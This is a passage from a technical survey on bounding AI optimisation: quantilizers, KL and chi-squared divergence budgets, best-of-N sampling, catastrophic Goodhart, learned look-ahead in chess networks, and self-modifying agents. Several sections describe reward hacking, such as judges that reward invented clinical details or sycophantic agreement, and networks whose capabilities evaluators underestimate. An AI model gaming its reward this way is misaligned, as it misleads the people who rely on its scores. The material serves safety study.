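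One reply is to improve the base distribution, for example by imitating only experts or by training a new base model on a quantilizer's choices. But retraining compounds the selection. Two rounds with q = 0.01 can make an action up to 10,000 times as likely as it was under the original model, so a designer has to measure the total selection relative to that model. Another reply is to limit selection only where it matters. MIRI mentions a "targeted-impact" quantilizer, which must have a low impact in a specified domain but not elsewhere, and so might keep more of the benefits of maximising.

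### Choosing afresh at every step

The factor of 1/q applies to a single choice. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of T steps, every step can multiply the probability of a sequence of actions by 1/q, so

Q(sequence) ≤ D(sequence)/q^T.

With q = 0.1 and six steps, choosing step by step can make a sequence up to a million times as likely. Choosing the whole plan at once limits the factor to 10. To stay within that limit while choosing step by step, the agent would need a q of about 0.68 at each step, which means discarding only the worst third of its options.

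Suppose an agent chooses two numbers between 0 and 1, its score is their sum, and the base distribution is uniform. If it quantilizes each number separately with q = 1/8, it chooses only numbers above 0.875 and scores 1.875 on average, but pairs in that range become 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. If it quantilizes over pairs with the same q, it picks at random among pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Its average score is then 1.67, and no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely.

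The larger factor doesn't matter if each decision does its own separate damage and earlier decisions don't affect later ones. Total expected damage then rises by at most a factor of 1/q, however many decisions there are. Compounding matters when harm comes from a combination of steps that are harmless individually. For example, suppose a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records the trades as zeros and ones, then runs the result as a program after a million trades. With q = 1/2, each trade taken alone looks at most twice as risky as one chosen by coin toss, but the million trades together could encode any million-bit program. The agent would produce a harmful program only if its scores happened to favour the trades that encode it, but the limit on each trade doesn't prevent this.

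Vanessa Kosoy's formulation, from 2018, applies the limit to an agent's behaviour over time instead of to its separate choices. It treats the decision as a game against an adversary who can attach a hidden penalty to any state of the world. The only restriction is that the average penalty must be no more than 1 under a trusted reference policy. If a penalty of 1 costs the agent η points, its worst-case value is

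E[reward] − η × max over states of (agent's share of time in the state / reference policy's share).

Both shares give less weight to later steps, as discounting does. Suppose η = 0.01 and the reference policy averages a reward of 0.5, so its worst-case value is 0.49. An agent that averages 0.9, and whose most overused state is 20 times as common as under the reference policy, has a worst-case value of 0.7. If an agent ever enters a state that the reference policy never visits, its worst-case value has no lower limit.

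The agent can therefore select strongly at particular steps as long as no state becomes much more common overall. Kosoy proves that when the agent knows how its environment works, an efficient algorithm can compute the best such policy, using much the same calculation as ordinary planning. The method assumes that harm depends on individual states. To cover the trading example, each state would have to include the full record of trades, which would create far too many states to compute with.

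### Setting q from measured errors

A designer still has to choose q. One proposal is to measure how accurate the proxy is on the base distribution and derive q from that. If the proxy overestimates true utility by at most k on average there, a quantilizer's true expected utility is at least

E_Q[proxy utility] − k/q,

and the designer can pick the q that makes this largest. In the four-plan example, k is 0.001 and the best choice is q = 0.01.

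A generalisation bound is a limit on a model's average error on new cases, which machine learning researchers usually estimate from test data. In the four-plan example, 10,000 test cases have only a 10% chance of including the harmful plan, so the measured error would usually be zero. But after 10,000 cases without an error, plans like the harmful one could still make up to 3 in 10,000 of the base distribution, at 95% confidence. A cautious designer therefore has to allow for an average error of 0.03, and the best guarantee then comes from q = 0.1. With less testing of the proxy, the designer would have to choose a larger q, which keeps the agent closer to imitation.

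A more elaborate version of the proposal gives the agent a probability distribution over possible utility functions and a bound on how reliable that distribution is. In a toy example with 40 policies, the best value of q fell from 0.63 to 0.02 as the agent's information improved. The best policy was sometimes not an exact quantilizer, because it also avoided the highest-scoring options when their estimates were too uncertain.

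*AISC team report* (2023), from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, concludes that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility function should maximise expected true utility rather than randomise. Such an agent would already expect extreme scores to be misleading. In one of the project's simulations, where some scores were much noisier than others, options with moderately high scores had the highest expected true value, and options with extreme scores were worth little more than average. In the four-plan example, an agent that knew about the damage would always choose the excellent plan, which has a true value of 3.

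The case for quantilizing therefore depends on the agent's beliefs being wrong in ways that nobody can correct in advance. The project's members consider this realistic, since an agent that looks for extreme options has to rely on prior assumptions where it has little data. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### A maximiser with limited output

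One criticism is that a quantilizer is no safer than a maximiser that can send only a short message. Suppose the maximiser receives a numbered list of 2ⁿ random draws from the base distribution and uses n bits to send back the number of the option it ranks highest. By the result for N draws, this multiplies the chance of harm by at most 2ⁿ, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ. The maximiser also performs about as well as the quantilizer, since a list of 1/q draws contains on average one option from the top fraction q. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore corresponds to a maximiser with about 6.6 bits of output, give or take a constant number of bits.

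The equivalence also works in the other direction if the base distribution consists of random computer programs or other strings of bits. The best n-bit string then makes up about 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution, so a quantilizer with q set to that fraction does at least as well as that string. Critics conclude that quantilizers have the same problems as AI systems whose designers rely on restricting output. For instance, a short message may tell someone to run a dangerous program.

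The comparison shows how much the agent selects, but the safety of a choice also depends on what the agent selects from. A 30-bit instruction to build a maximiser has a probability of about one in a billion among random strings, so 30 bits of selection are enough to find it. People may give such an instruction far more or far less often than that. The constant can matter too, since ten extra bits allow about 1,000 times as much risk.

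## Information costs, divergence budgets and best-of-N sampling

A quantilizer caps how much more likely any single option can become. Other models of bounded agents, and the usual methods for training language models, penalize the agent's average departure from a default. A penalty on the average can still allow one rare option to become tens of thousands of times as likely.

### Utility minus an information cost

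The agent that Ortega and colleagues describe has a default probability p₀(x) for each option. After deliberating, it picks options with new probabilities P(x), which it chooses to maximise

Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/p₀(x)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the KL divergence from the default, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and 1/β is the utility deducted for each nat.

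The logarithm comes from a simple model of search, in which an agent draws options from the default until one is in a target set. If the target has probability p, this takes 1/p draws on average. Ortega and colleagues require the cost to vary continuously with p and to be higher for rarer targets. They also require that narrowing the options in two stages has the same total cost as doing it in one, so that going from a million candidates to a thousand and then to one costs as much as going straight to one. Only a multiple of ln(1/p) meets all these conditions.

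To find the best P, let

P*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(x) × exp(βU(x)) over all options. Solving for U(x) and substituting it into the objective gives

(1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(P ‖ P*).

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so P* is the unique best choice. P* is the softmax rule, which also appears in the most common version of quantal response equilibrium.

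The parameter β measures how far the agent can pursue its utility. When β is close to 0, the agent can use so little information that it stays close to its default behaviour. As β grows, the agent comes closer to maximising utility. With β = 2.3, each extra point of utility makes an option about ten times as likely relative to its default probability. Ortega and colleagues also allow negative values of β, which describe an adversary that favours low utility.

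This objective looks like the kind that Ortega and colleagues reject, where an agent maximises utility minus a penalty for thinking. Their own agent pursues its utility without calculating that trade-off, until it runs out of resources at a moment it could not foresee. Only an outside observer sees the result as a compromise between utility and resource use.

An agent can follow the softmax rule without listing its options. It draws an option x from the default distribution, accepts it with probability exp(β(U(x) − U_max)), where U_max is the highest available utility, and otherwise draws again. The expected number of draws is exp(βU_max)/Z, which is also the largest factor by which the rule multiplies any option's probability. So this agent, like a satisficer that samples at random, can multiply a risk by at most its expected number of draws. In a simulation with a million policies, the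 number of policies the agent inspected grew roughly in proportion to β, while its average utility rose ever more slowly.

In rational inattention, a theory by the economist Christopher Sims, learning about the world carries the same kind of penalty. The penalty is proportional to the average KL divergence between the agent's distribution over actions in each situation and its overall distribution. The solution is again a softmax, but the default is now the agent's own average behaviour. The agent chooses that default along with everything else, so a designer can't vouch for it in advance.

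The theory also predicts which facts an agent will ignore. Suppose a guard has to decide whether to raise an alarm, and earns 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of danger is 10%, the guard never checks unless β exceeds ln 9, or about 2.2. If the chance is one in a million, β has to exceed about 13.8.

### What a KL budget allows

For best-of-N sampling from a default, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, credit Ahmad Beirami and colleagues with the bound

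KL ≤ ln N − 1 + 1/N.

For N = 100, the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the base distribution, ln N − (N − 1)/N, gives about 3.6 nats. The method chooses among 100 random draws, so it raises the chance of a 1-in-100,000 event to at most 1 in 1,000.

Another policy with the same KL divergence can be far more dangerous. Suppose it deliberately causes the event with probability 0.37 and otherwise behaves like the default. Its KL divergence is

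0.37 × ln(0.37/0.00001) + 0.63 × ln(0.63/0.99999) ≈ 3.9 − 0.3 = 3.6.

This policy makes the event 37,000 times as likely, a log-ratio of 10.5. The log-ratio for everything else is about −0.5, which brings the average down to 3.6. Under best-of-100, no output becomes more than 100 times as likely, so no log-ratio exceeds 4.6. KL divergence measures the average log-ratio, but a useful ceiling on rare harm requires a limit on the largest one.

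A KL budget does give some guarantee. If a policy's KL divergence is at most K, an event with default probability p happens with probability at most

(K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

But this ceiling falls only logarithmically as p shrinks. A budget of 3.6 nats guarantees a risk of at most 1 in 1,000 only if the default causes the event no more than about once in 10¹⁵⁷³ decisions. Even with a budget of 0.1 nats, an event that the default causes once in 100,000 decisions can happen up to 1.6% of the time.

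This matters even if the agent doesn't seek out harm. In the four-plan example for quantilizers, the plans score from 1 to 4. The top-scoring plan has a default probability of 0.00001, but it does 100 points of damage that isn't counted in its score. The table compares quantilizers with softmax agents that reach about the same average score.

| Rule | Average score | KL divergence | Chance of the harmful plan |
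|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.10 | 2.30 | 0.0001 |
| Softmax, β = 2.3 | 2.04 | 1.37 | 0.0036 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 3.00 | 4.61 | 0.001 |
| Softmax, β = 4.6 | 2.99 | 4.39 | 0.083 |

In each pair, the softmax agent stays closer to the default as measured by KL divergence, but it is at least 36 times as likely to choose the harmful plan. Even so, the softmax rule can multiply an option's probability by at most exp(β × the range of scores). With a range of 3 points, this limit is about 1,000 for β = 2.3 and about a million for β = 4.6. There is no limit if scores can be arbitrarily high.

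KL divergence is more informative for quantities that vary within a fixed range. Aminian and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that, when rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a policy's average true reward can exceed the default policy's by at most R_max × √(KL/2). This bound is about 31% of the range for best-of-2. For best-of-100 it is larger than the whole range, so it adds no constraint.

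### When scoring errors have heavy tails

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then train a language model to maximise that reward, often with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether the penalty makes up for mistakes in the reward model. They write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error.

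The answer depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and a light tail otherwise. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the default, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. In their proof, the policy raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

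For example, suppose the default policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Another policy can raise the average reward by at least 10 if it gets a reward above 10,000 once in every 1,000 outputs, which takes a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats from the default. If it gets rewards above a million instead, it can do so less often, and the same increase takes only 0.0003 nats. If the default's probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ, raising the average by 10 would take at least 7.6 nats.

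If the true utility has a light tail, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in its average. A policy can therefore have an enormous proxy reward while doing no better than the default in true utility. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A more encouraging theorem applies when the error and the true utility are independent and both have light tails. If the true utility also has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true utility without limit.

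Similar results hold for an agent that picks at random among all options whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's errors are independent and have sufficiently heavy tails, the agent's average true utility returns to the default's as the threshold rises. In this setting, a quantilizer with an extremely small q gains nothing over imitation.

Kwa and colleagues show that, without the independence assumption, light-tailed errors with an average of zero are not enough to ensure that selecting for higher proxy scores keeps raising true utility. In their example, true utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for ordinary options, those with a true utility between −1 and 1. The scores of ordinary options contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the options that pass a very high threshold are therefore ordinary ones with lucky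 scores, so their average true utility never rises much above 1.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats of divergence and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the search could easily have missed a better one.

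Experiments with other reward models have found that true performance falls under heavy optimisation, so tail weight doesn't explain every failure. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depend on the true utility. A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would ignore the largest gains and losses. A cap also doesn't prevent the policy that causes a rare harm 37% of the time.

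### When the default is itself a prediction

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines a KL penalty relative to a Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of many hypotheses about what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator has to assign some probability to behaviour that the person would never choose.

Suppose the person would never open a certain valve, but the imitator has not seen enough to be sure and gives opening it a probability of 1%. An agent that always opens the valve has a KL divergence of only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the imitator, although its divergence from the person is infinite. Even a limit on the maximum probability ratio gives little protection here, because the imitator used as the default is already unsafe.

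The paper instead proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action a high probability only if every sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the trusted person does. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. This replaces a rule against doing what the person is known never to do with the rule "Don't do anything I might never do". If the imitator considers enough hypotheses, a KL penalty relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the trusted person.

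Pessimistic imitation requires continuing human supervision. The imitator may assign every action a probability of zero, in which case no policy stays within any finite divergence budget. At best, the method restores the protection of a KL penalty relative to the real person, which still allows rare harms to become common.

### Chi-squared penalties

A chi-squared penalty charges much more for making a rare option common. It depends on a policy's average ratio to the default,

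C = Σ P(x) × P(x)/p₀(x),

and the chi-squared divergence is (C − 1)/2. A few very large ratios raise C sharply, whereas their logarithms hardly affect KL divergence. The policy that causes the 1-in-100,000 event 37% of the time has a C of nearly 14,000. For best-of-100 the figure is about 50.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a ceiling on harm:

P(harm) ≤ √(C × p).

The next table shows how likely a 1-in-100,000 event can become if a policy only has to match best-of-100 on one measure.

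| Measure | Value for best-of-100 | Highest possible chance of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 100 | 0.001 |
| Average ratio, C | 50 | 0.022 |
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 0.37 |

The same inequality limits how much a scorer's mistakes can mislead the agent. If ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on outputs from the default, its average error on the agent's outputs is at most √(C × ε²). This bound holds even for heavy-tailed errors, as long as ε² is finite. In the example where the default exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t³, raising the average reward by 10 requires a C of at least 134, so a small chi-squared budget rules out that increase.

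The policy that maximises average score minus b times the chi-squared divergence has the form

P(x) = p₀(x) × max(0, (score(x) − λ)/b),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An option's probability now grows in proportion to its score above λ, whereas the softmax rule makes it grow exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and R_max, no option becomes more than 1 + R_max/b times as likely. With R_max = 1 and b = 0.01, the ceiling is 101, while a softmax agent with the same price on KL divergence could multiply some probabilities by nearly e¹⁰⁰. In the four-plan example, chi-squared agents that match the two softmax agents' average scores choose the harmful plan with probabilities of about 0.0002 and 0.002, compared with 0.0036 and 0.083.

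### Why more samples first help and then hurt

Best-of-N strictly limits risk for any given N, but the limit rises with N. Its results in the four-plan example are as follows.

| Samples, N | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 2.63 | 2.53 |
| 230 | 2.90 | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | 3.01 | 2.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.10 | −6.42 |

At first, extra samples mostly turn up good plans that are fairly common. Once the agent almost always has an excellent plan to choose from, more samples mainly give it more chances to find the harmful one.

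The benefits of sampling also tend to grow slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers outputs whose true rewards follow a normal distribution. Even with a perfect scorer, the expected reward of the best of N samples exceeds the average by at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises this limit from 3.0 to 4.3, while the ceiling on risk rises 100-fold. For a simple model with an imperfect scorer, the paper proves that a suitably pessimistic selection rule strictly outperforms best-of-N.

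Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how well any method of this kind can do. The method may draw outputs from the default and see each one's score and default probability, but not its true reward. Regret here is in true reward, relative to a chosen comparison policy. For any such method, there are cases where

regret ≥ ¼ √(C × ε²).

Here C is the average ratio of the comparison policy's probabilities to the default's, and ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the default's outputs. If the comparison policy always gives the best answer, and the default gives that answer once in 100 tries, then C = 100. With a typical scoring error of ε = 0.05, the regret is at least 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. More computation can't reduce it, because the sampled scores don't contain the missing information.

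Best-of-N often falls short of this limit. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, Huang and colleagues show that its regret is at most

R_max × C/N + √(N × ε²).

The first part shrinks as the method finds better answers, while the second grows because choosing among N draws can make a scoring error up to N times as likely. Even with the best N, the regret may be proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. When ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large. Best-of-N matches the lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor, when the comparison policy's largest ratio to the default is close to its average ratio.

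As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism, which applies a chi-squared penalty while sampling. The algorithm draws N outputs to estimate λ. It then draws more outputs and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. The penalty b sets how strongly the algorithm selects, so a larger N only makes the sampling more accurate. With the right b, regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, and the performance guarantee holds however large N becomes. But choosing b well requires estimates of C and ε.

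Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics, harder mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using up to 8,192 samples per question. With the language model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four scorers, best-of-N lowered accuracy on the school problems by 5.6% relative to the model alone. Pessimism raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest scorer, the results for best-of-N and pessimism were 13.1% and 12.4% on the school problems, and 21.7% and 26.7% on the harder ones. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison used the best value of b for each task. Pessimism's clearest benefit is avoiding the decline in accuracy when the scorer is poor.

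*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defends best-of-N by changing the measure of success to win rate, which is how often the method's output beats the comparison policy's. Best-of-N is optimal by this measure, up to a logarithmic factor. But a win rate can't show that a method is safe, because it counts a disaster the same as any other loss, though it may be a sensible way to rate chat answers.

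### Finding the turning point

A developer who can measure the true reward on a sample of outputs can try to stop increasing N where that reward peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that the true reward changes direction at most once as N increases, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, uses outputs with both proxy and true scores to calculate where the true reward stops improving.

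Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the proxy score and for the top 1 in 10,000, and 0 for the rest. The average true reward is then 0.49 with one sample, 0.90 with 10, 0.10 with 1,000 and almost 1 with 100,000. The conclusion holds if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.

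In one of their experiments, the proxy was misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Choosing among the samples by a softmax rule with a well-tuned β, instead of always taking the one with the highest proxy score, raised the true reward by about 10% with around 50 or more samples. In another, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Tuning β kept the true reward at its peak. Where the proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, the best choice was to leave the default unchanged.

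They also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples and keeps the best. With percentiles in place of raw scores, this method comes within 0.007 nats of the softmax rule with the same average score. Percentiles also make the softmax rule much safer. When β is large, the rule then multiplies an output's probability by at most about β, while with raw scores this factor can grow exponentially with β.

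Another approach is to correct the scorer before optimising. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs experts should label. Labelling typical outputs from the default rarely reveals rare errors. Their method, envelope sampling, considers every reward function within a stated distance of the current scorer. It gives each output a weight equal to the highest probability that a model trained on any of those rewards would assign to it, then draws the outputs to label in proportion to these weights. Their bound on regret is

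(β/2) × (largest ratio) × (variance of the remaining error).

The ratio compares the models that training might produce with the distribution of labelled outputs. Envelope sampling minimizes the worst-case ratio.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tried this on a model that writes clinical notes. The AI judge scoring the notes favoured complete ones, so it rewarded invented vital signs, which were rare in the original model's notes. They used eight notes, labelled by another AI model in place of physicians, to revise the judge's instructions, and then trained the note-writing model. When the eight notes were typical ones, the share of outputs with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% before training to 19.8% after. When the eight came from envelope sampling, the share after training was 1.0%.

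Their other experiment involved no training. A model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. They used the model's answer probabilities to calculate how optimising against the judge would change its error rate. The model's own error rate was 3.1%, and optimising against the uncorrected judge would raise it to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on typical answers left the calculated rate above 33%, while 256 labels from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%. The theory assumes that the true reward lies within the stated distance of the judge, which a developer usually can't check.

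Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. They draw on results for particular families of distributions, in which the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between the proxy and the true goal. Further optimisation keeps helping if this tail is lighter than the true goal's, but becomes useless and then harmful as the tail gets heavier. They conclude that nobody can know the tail of the gap for a general-purpose system, because nobody can write down the system's true goal. They recommend limiting optimisation on principle, for example by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin.

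The experiments with HedgeTune and envelope sampling show that this claim is too strong when people can judge outputs after seeing them. It is more convincing for rare and severe errors. In the four-plan example, a developer who labels 10,000 outputs from the default will probably miss the harmful plan. The true reward would then seem to rise with every extra sample, though it peaks at about 230 samples. A safety margin is also hard to set without knowing roughly where the peak is.

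We can limit risk by capping the ratio of an output's new probability to its default probability, without knowing where the true reward peaks. As with a quantilizer, if 10,000 outputs sampled from the default are all harmless, we can be 95% confident that the default's chance of harm is at most about 3 in 10,000. Best-of-10 makes any output at most 10 times as likely, so the chance of harm is then at most about 3 in 1,000.

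## Optimisation that a limit on search does not count

Best-of-10 limits only the choice among ten samples. Training has already optimised the model that writes those samples, and a sample may contain a command that starts another optimiser. A limit on sampling covers neither the training nor the other optimiser, so the completeness and persistence premises can both fail.

### Search stored before the game

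The chess engine Stockfish chooses a move by searching through continuations. A neural network can store some of the results of such a search during training and use them later without repeating the search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested the limits of this approach in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one machine 8,864 days.

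They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. During a game, the program uses the network to score each legal move once, then plays the highest-scoring move. It still compares options by score, but it has only about 30 to compare and simulates no replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so memorised positions can't explain the puzzle result.

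The network remained weaker than engines that search. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that also included Leela Chess Zero, which combines neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's move-choosing network | None | 2292 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Scores each legal move once | 2299 |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 |
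| Leela | 400 simulations per move | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 |

Under the usual rating formula, a gap of 636 points means the network would score about 2.5% against the strongest player in the table. When several moves looked certain to win, the network also sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game, so in those positions the program let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves.

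In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how well training substitutes for search during play in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks by self-play and varied the size of their search from 1 to 512 positions. On a 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute allowed the same strength with about 1/15 of the compute during play, until the search covered only a single position. At that rate, 100 times the training compute allows the same strength with 1/225 of the compute during play. So a limit on search during play doesn't limit the agent's strength unless something also limits its training.

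Jones was surprised that search during play could replace so much training. The suggested reason is that search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position.

More recent chess networks store more skill. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes networks designed for playing strength rather than for copying an engine, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these outperform their own at a similar size. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) start from the strongest network of this kind, which learned by imitating a search, and train it further on games against itself, with no search at any point. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on mate-in-four puzzles rose from 77% to 81%, while its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. A version trained only on puzzles solved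 more of them but lost about 260 rating points, so the skill a network stores depends heavily on what its training rewards.

Miłosz and colleagues avoid calling these networks grandmasters because the evidence comes from online blitz games and matches between engines. Engines that search have also improved. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. These ratings come from a different pool of players, so they aren't comparable with the 2895.

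### Look-ahead inside a network

Stockfish searches explicitly, using code that lists moves and checks where they lead. A network without such code might still work through future moves in its internal calculations, or it might go straight from the position to a move, using learned rules such as "attack two pieces at once with a knight".

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found internal look-ahead in Leela's move-choosing network. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. Using the network's internal activity, a simple classifier could identify the player's best follow-up to the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy.

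Jenner and colleagues also showed that the network uses this information. In one layer, they replaced the activity for the square where the follow-up move would land with activity from a slightly altered position. This reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The same change on other squares usually had a much smaller effect. They chose puzzles where the network was likely to look ahead, and they don't claim that it does so in every position.

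Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the effect up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, though the signal at that distance was weak. The network also represented more than one line of play, and when Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered for one, it often switched to another.

Similar planning appears in networks that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error, without a search program to imitate. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans inside such a network and changed its behaviour by altering them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the planning method. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When a path meets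 an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another path take over.

A network may also find a good move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network had the winning move but the network chose another. The look-ahead worked normally, but later layers favoured quieter moves that kept the king safe. Weakening these preferences recovered the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. An evaluator who saw only the final moves would therefore underestimate what the network can work out. Counting calls to a search program would not detect the look-ahead either, because the network makes no such calls.

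### Does training favour inner search?

Some researchers expect training to produce networks that search internally for ways to achieve a goal. They argue that training favours simple solutions, and that a search procedure with a simple goal is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a post from August 2022, disputes the claim that training favours networks that search, meaning networks that evaluate a number of candidates and return the best. A short program may be very slow, like one that sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. But gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network whose computation and memory per decision are fixed in advance. A network that uses these to compare candidates has less left for a better direct rule, so the post predicts that training will produce something closer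 to a bundle of heuristics.

The post allows several exceptions:

- Training may favour inner search in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes.
- Future training methods might put more pressure on networks to be compact, as the limited size of the genome does in evolution.
- The argument doesn't cover other kinds of optimisation, such as a thermostat's control of temperature.

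The later findings in Sokoban fit the exception for mazes. The chess findings are harder to classify, because following two lines of play is very different from comparing thousands of positions. Replying to the post, the researcher John Wentworth objected to its definition of search. He described search as any general method for solving problems, and said that skilled human problem-solvers spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies rather than on listing options. The post's author agreed that search is a matter of degree.

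If the argument is right, many powerful networks do little search of their own, and a limit on search would hardly constrain them. The post speculates that such networks may fail less catastrophically than searching ones in unfamiliar situations, but it offers no evidence and says both kinds could be lethal if capable enough. A direct rule can do as much damage as the search it replaces. In the two-button example, a network trained on the score would learn to press the right-hand button, and it would then flood the town without comparing the two options.

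To satisfy the completeness premise, a designer would have to count the selection that produced the rule. Suppose the designer draws 1,000 rules at random from a source in which one in a million is harmful, and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance of keeping a harmful rule is at most one in 1,000, by the same reasoning as for best-of-N sampling. If the agent only follows that rule, its own search adds no risk, but the designer's search may already have multiplied the risk by 1,000. Gradient descent doesn't draw rules independently at random, so counting its steps doesn't limit the risk in this way. The designer can instead test the finished network and treat it as a new default, but those tests may miss rare harms.

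### Agents that change themselves

Even a bound that covers all of an agent's optimisation at the start may not continue to do so. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies an agent that chooses, at every step, an action and the policy it will use at the next step. The agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 per step and discounts later rewards by a factor γ, so its expected total discounted reward from any point onwards is at most 1/(1 − γ).

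The agent's optimisation is imperfect, but only slightly. At the start, its expected discounted reward is within ε of the best possible. Tětek and colleagues prove that by step t, its expected future reward may have fallen below what the original policy would earn from there by as much as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The proof discounts the loss at step t back to the start, where a loss of δ counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent was within ε of the best at the start, so γ^(t−1) × δ can't exceed ε. Dividing by γ^(t−1) gives the first part of the formula, and the second part is the largest possible loss.

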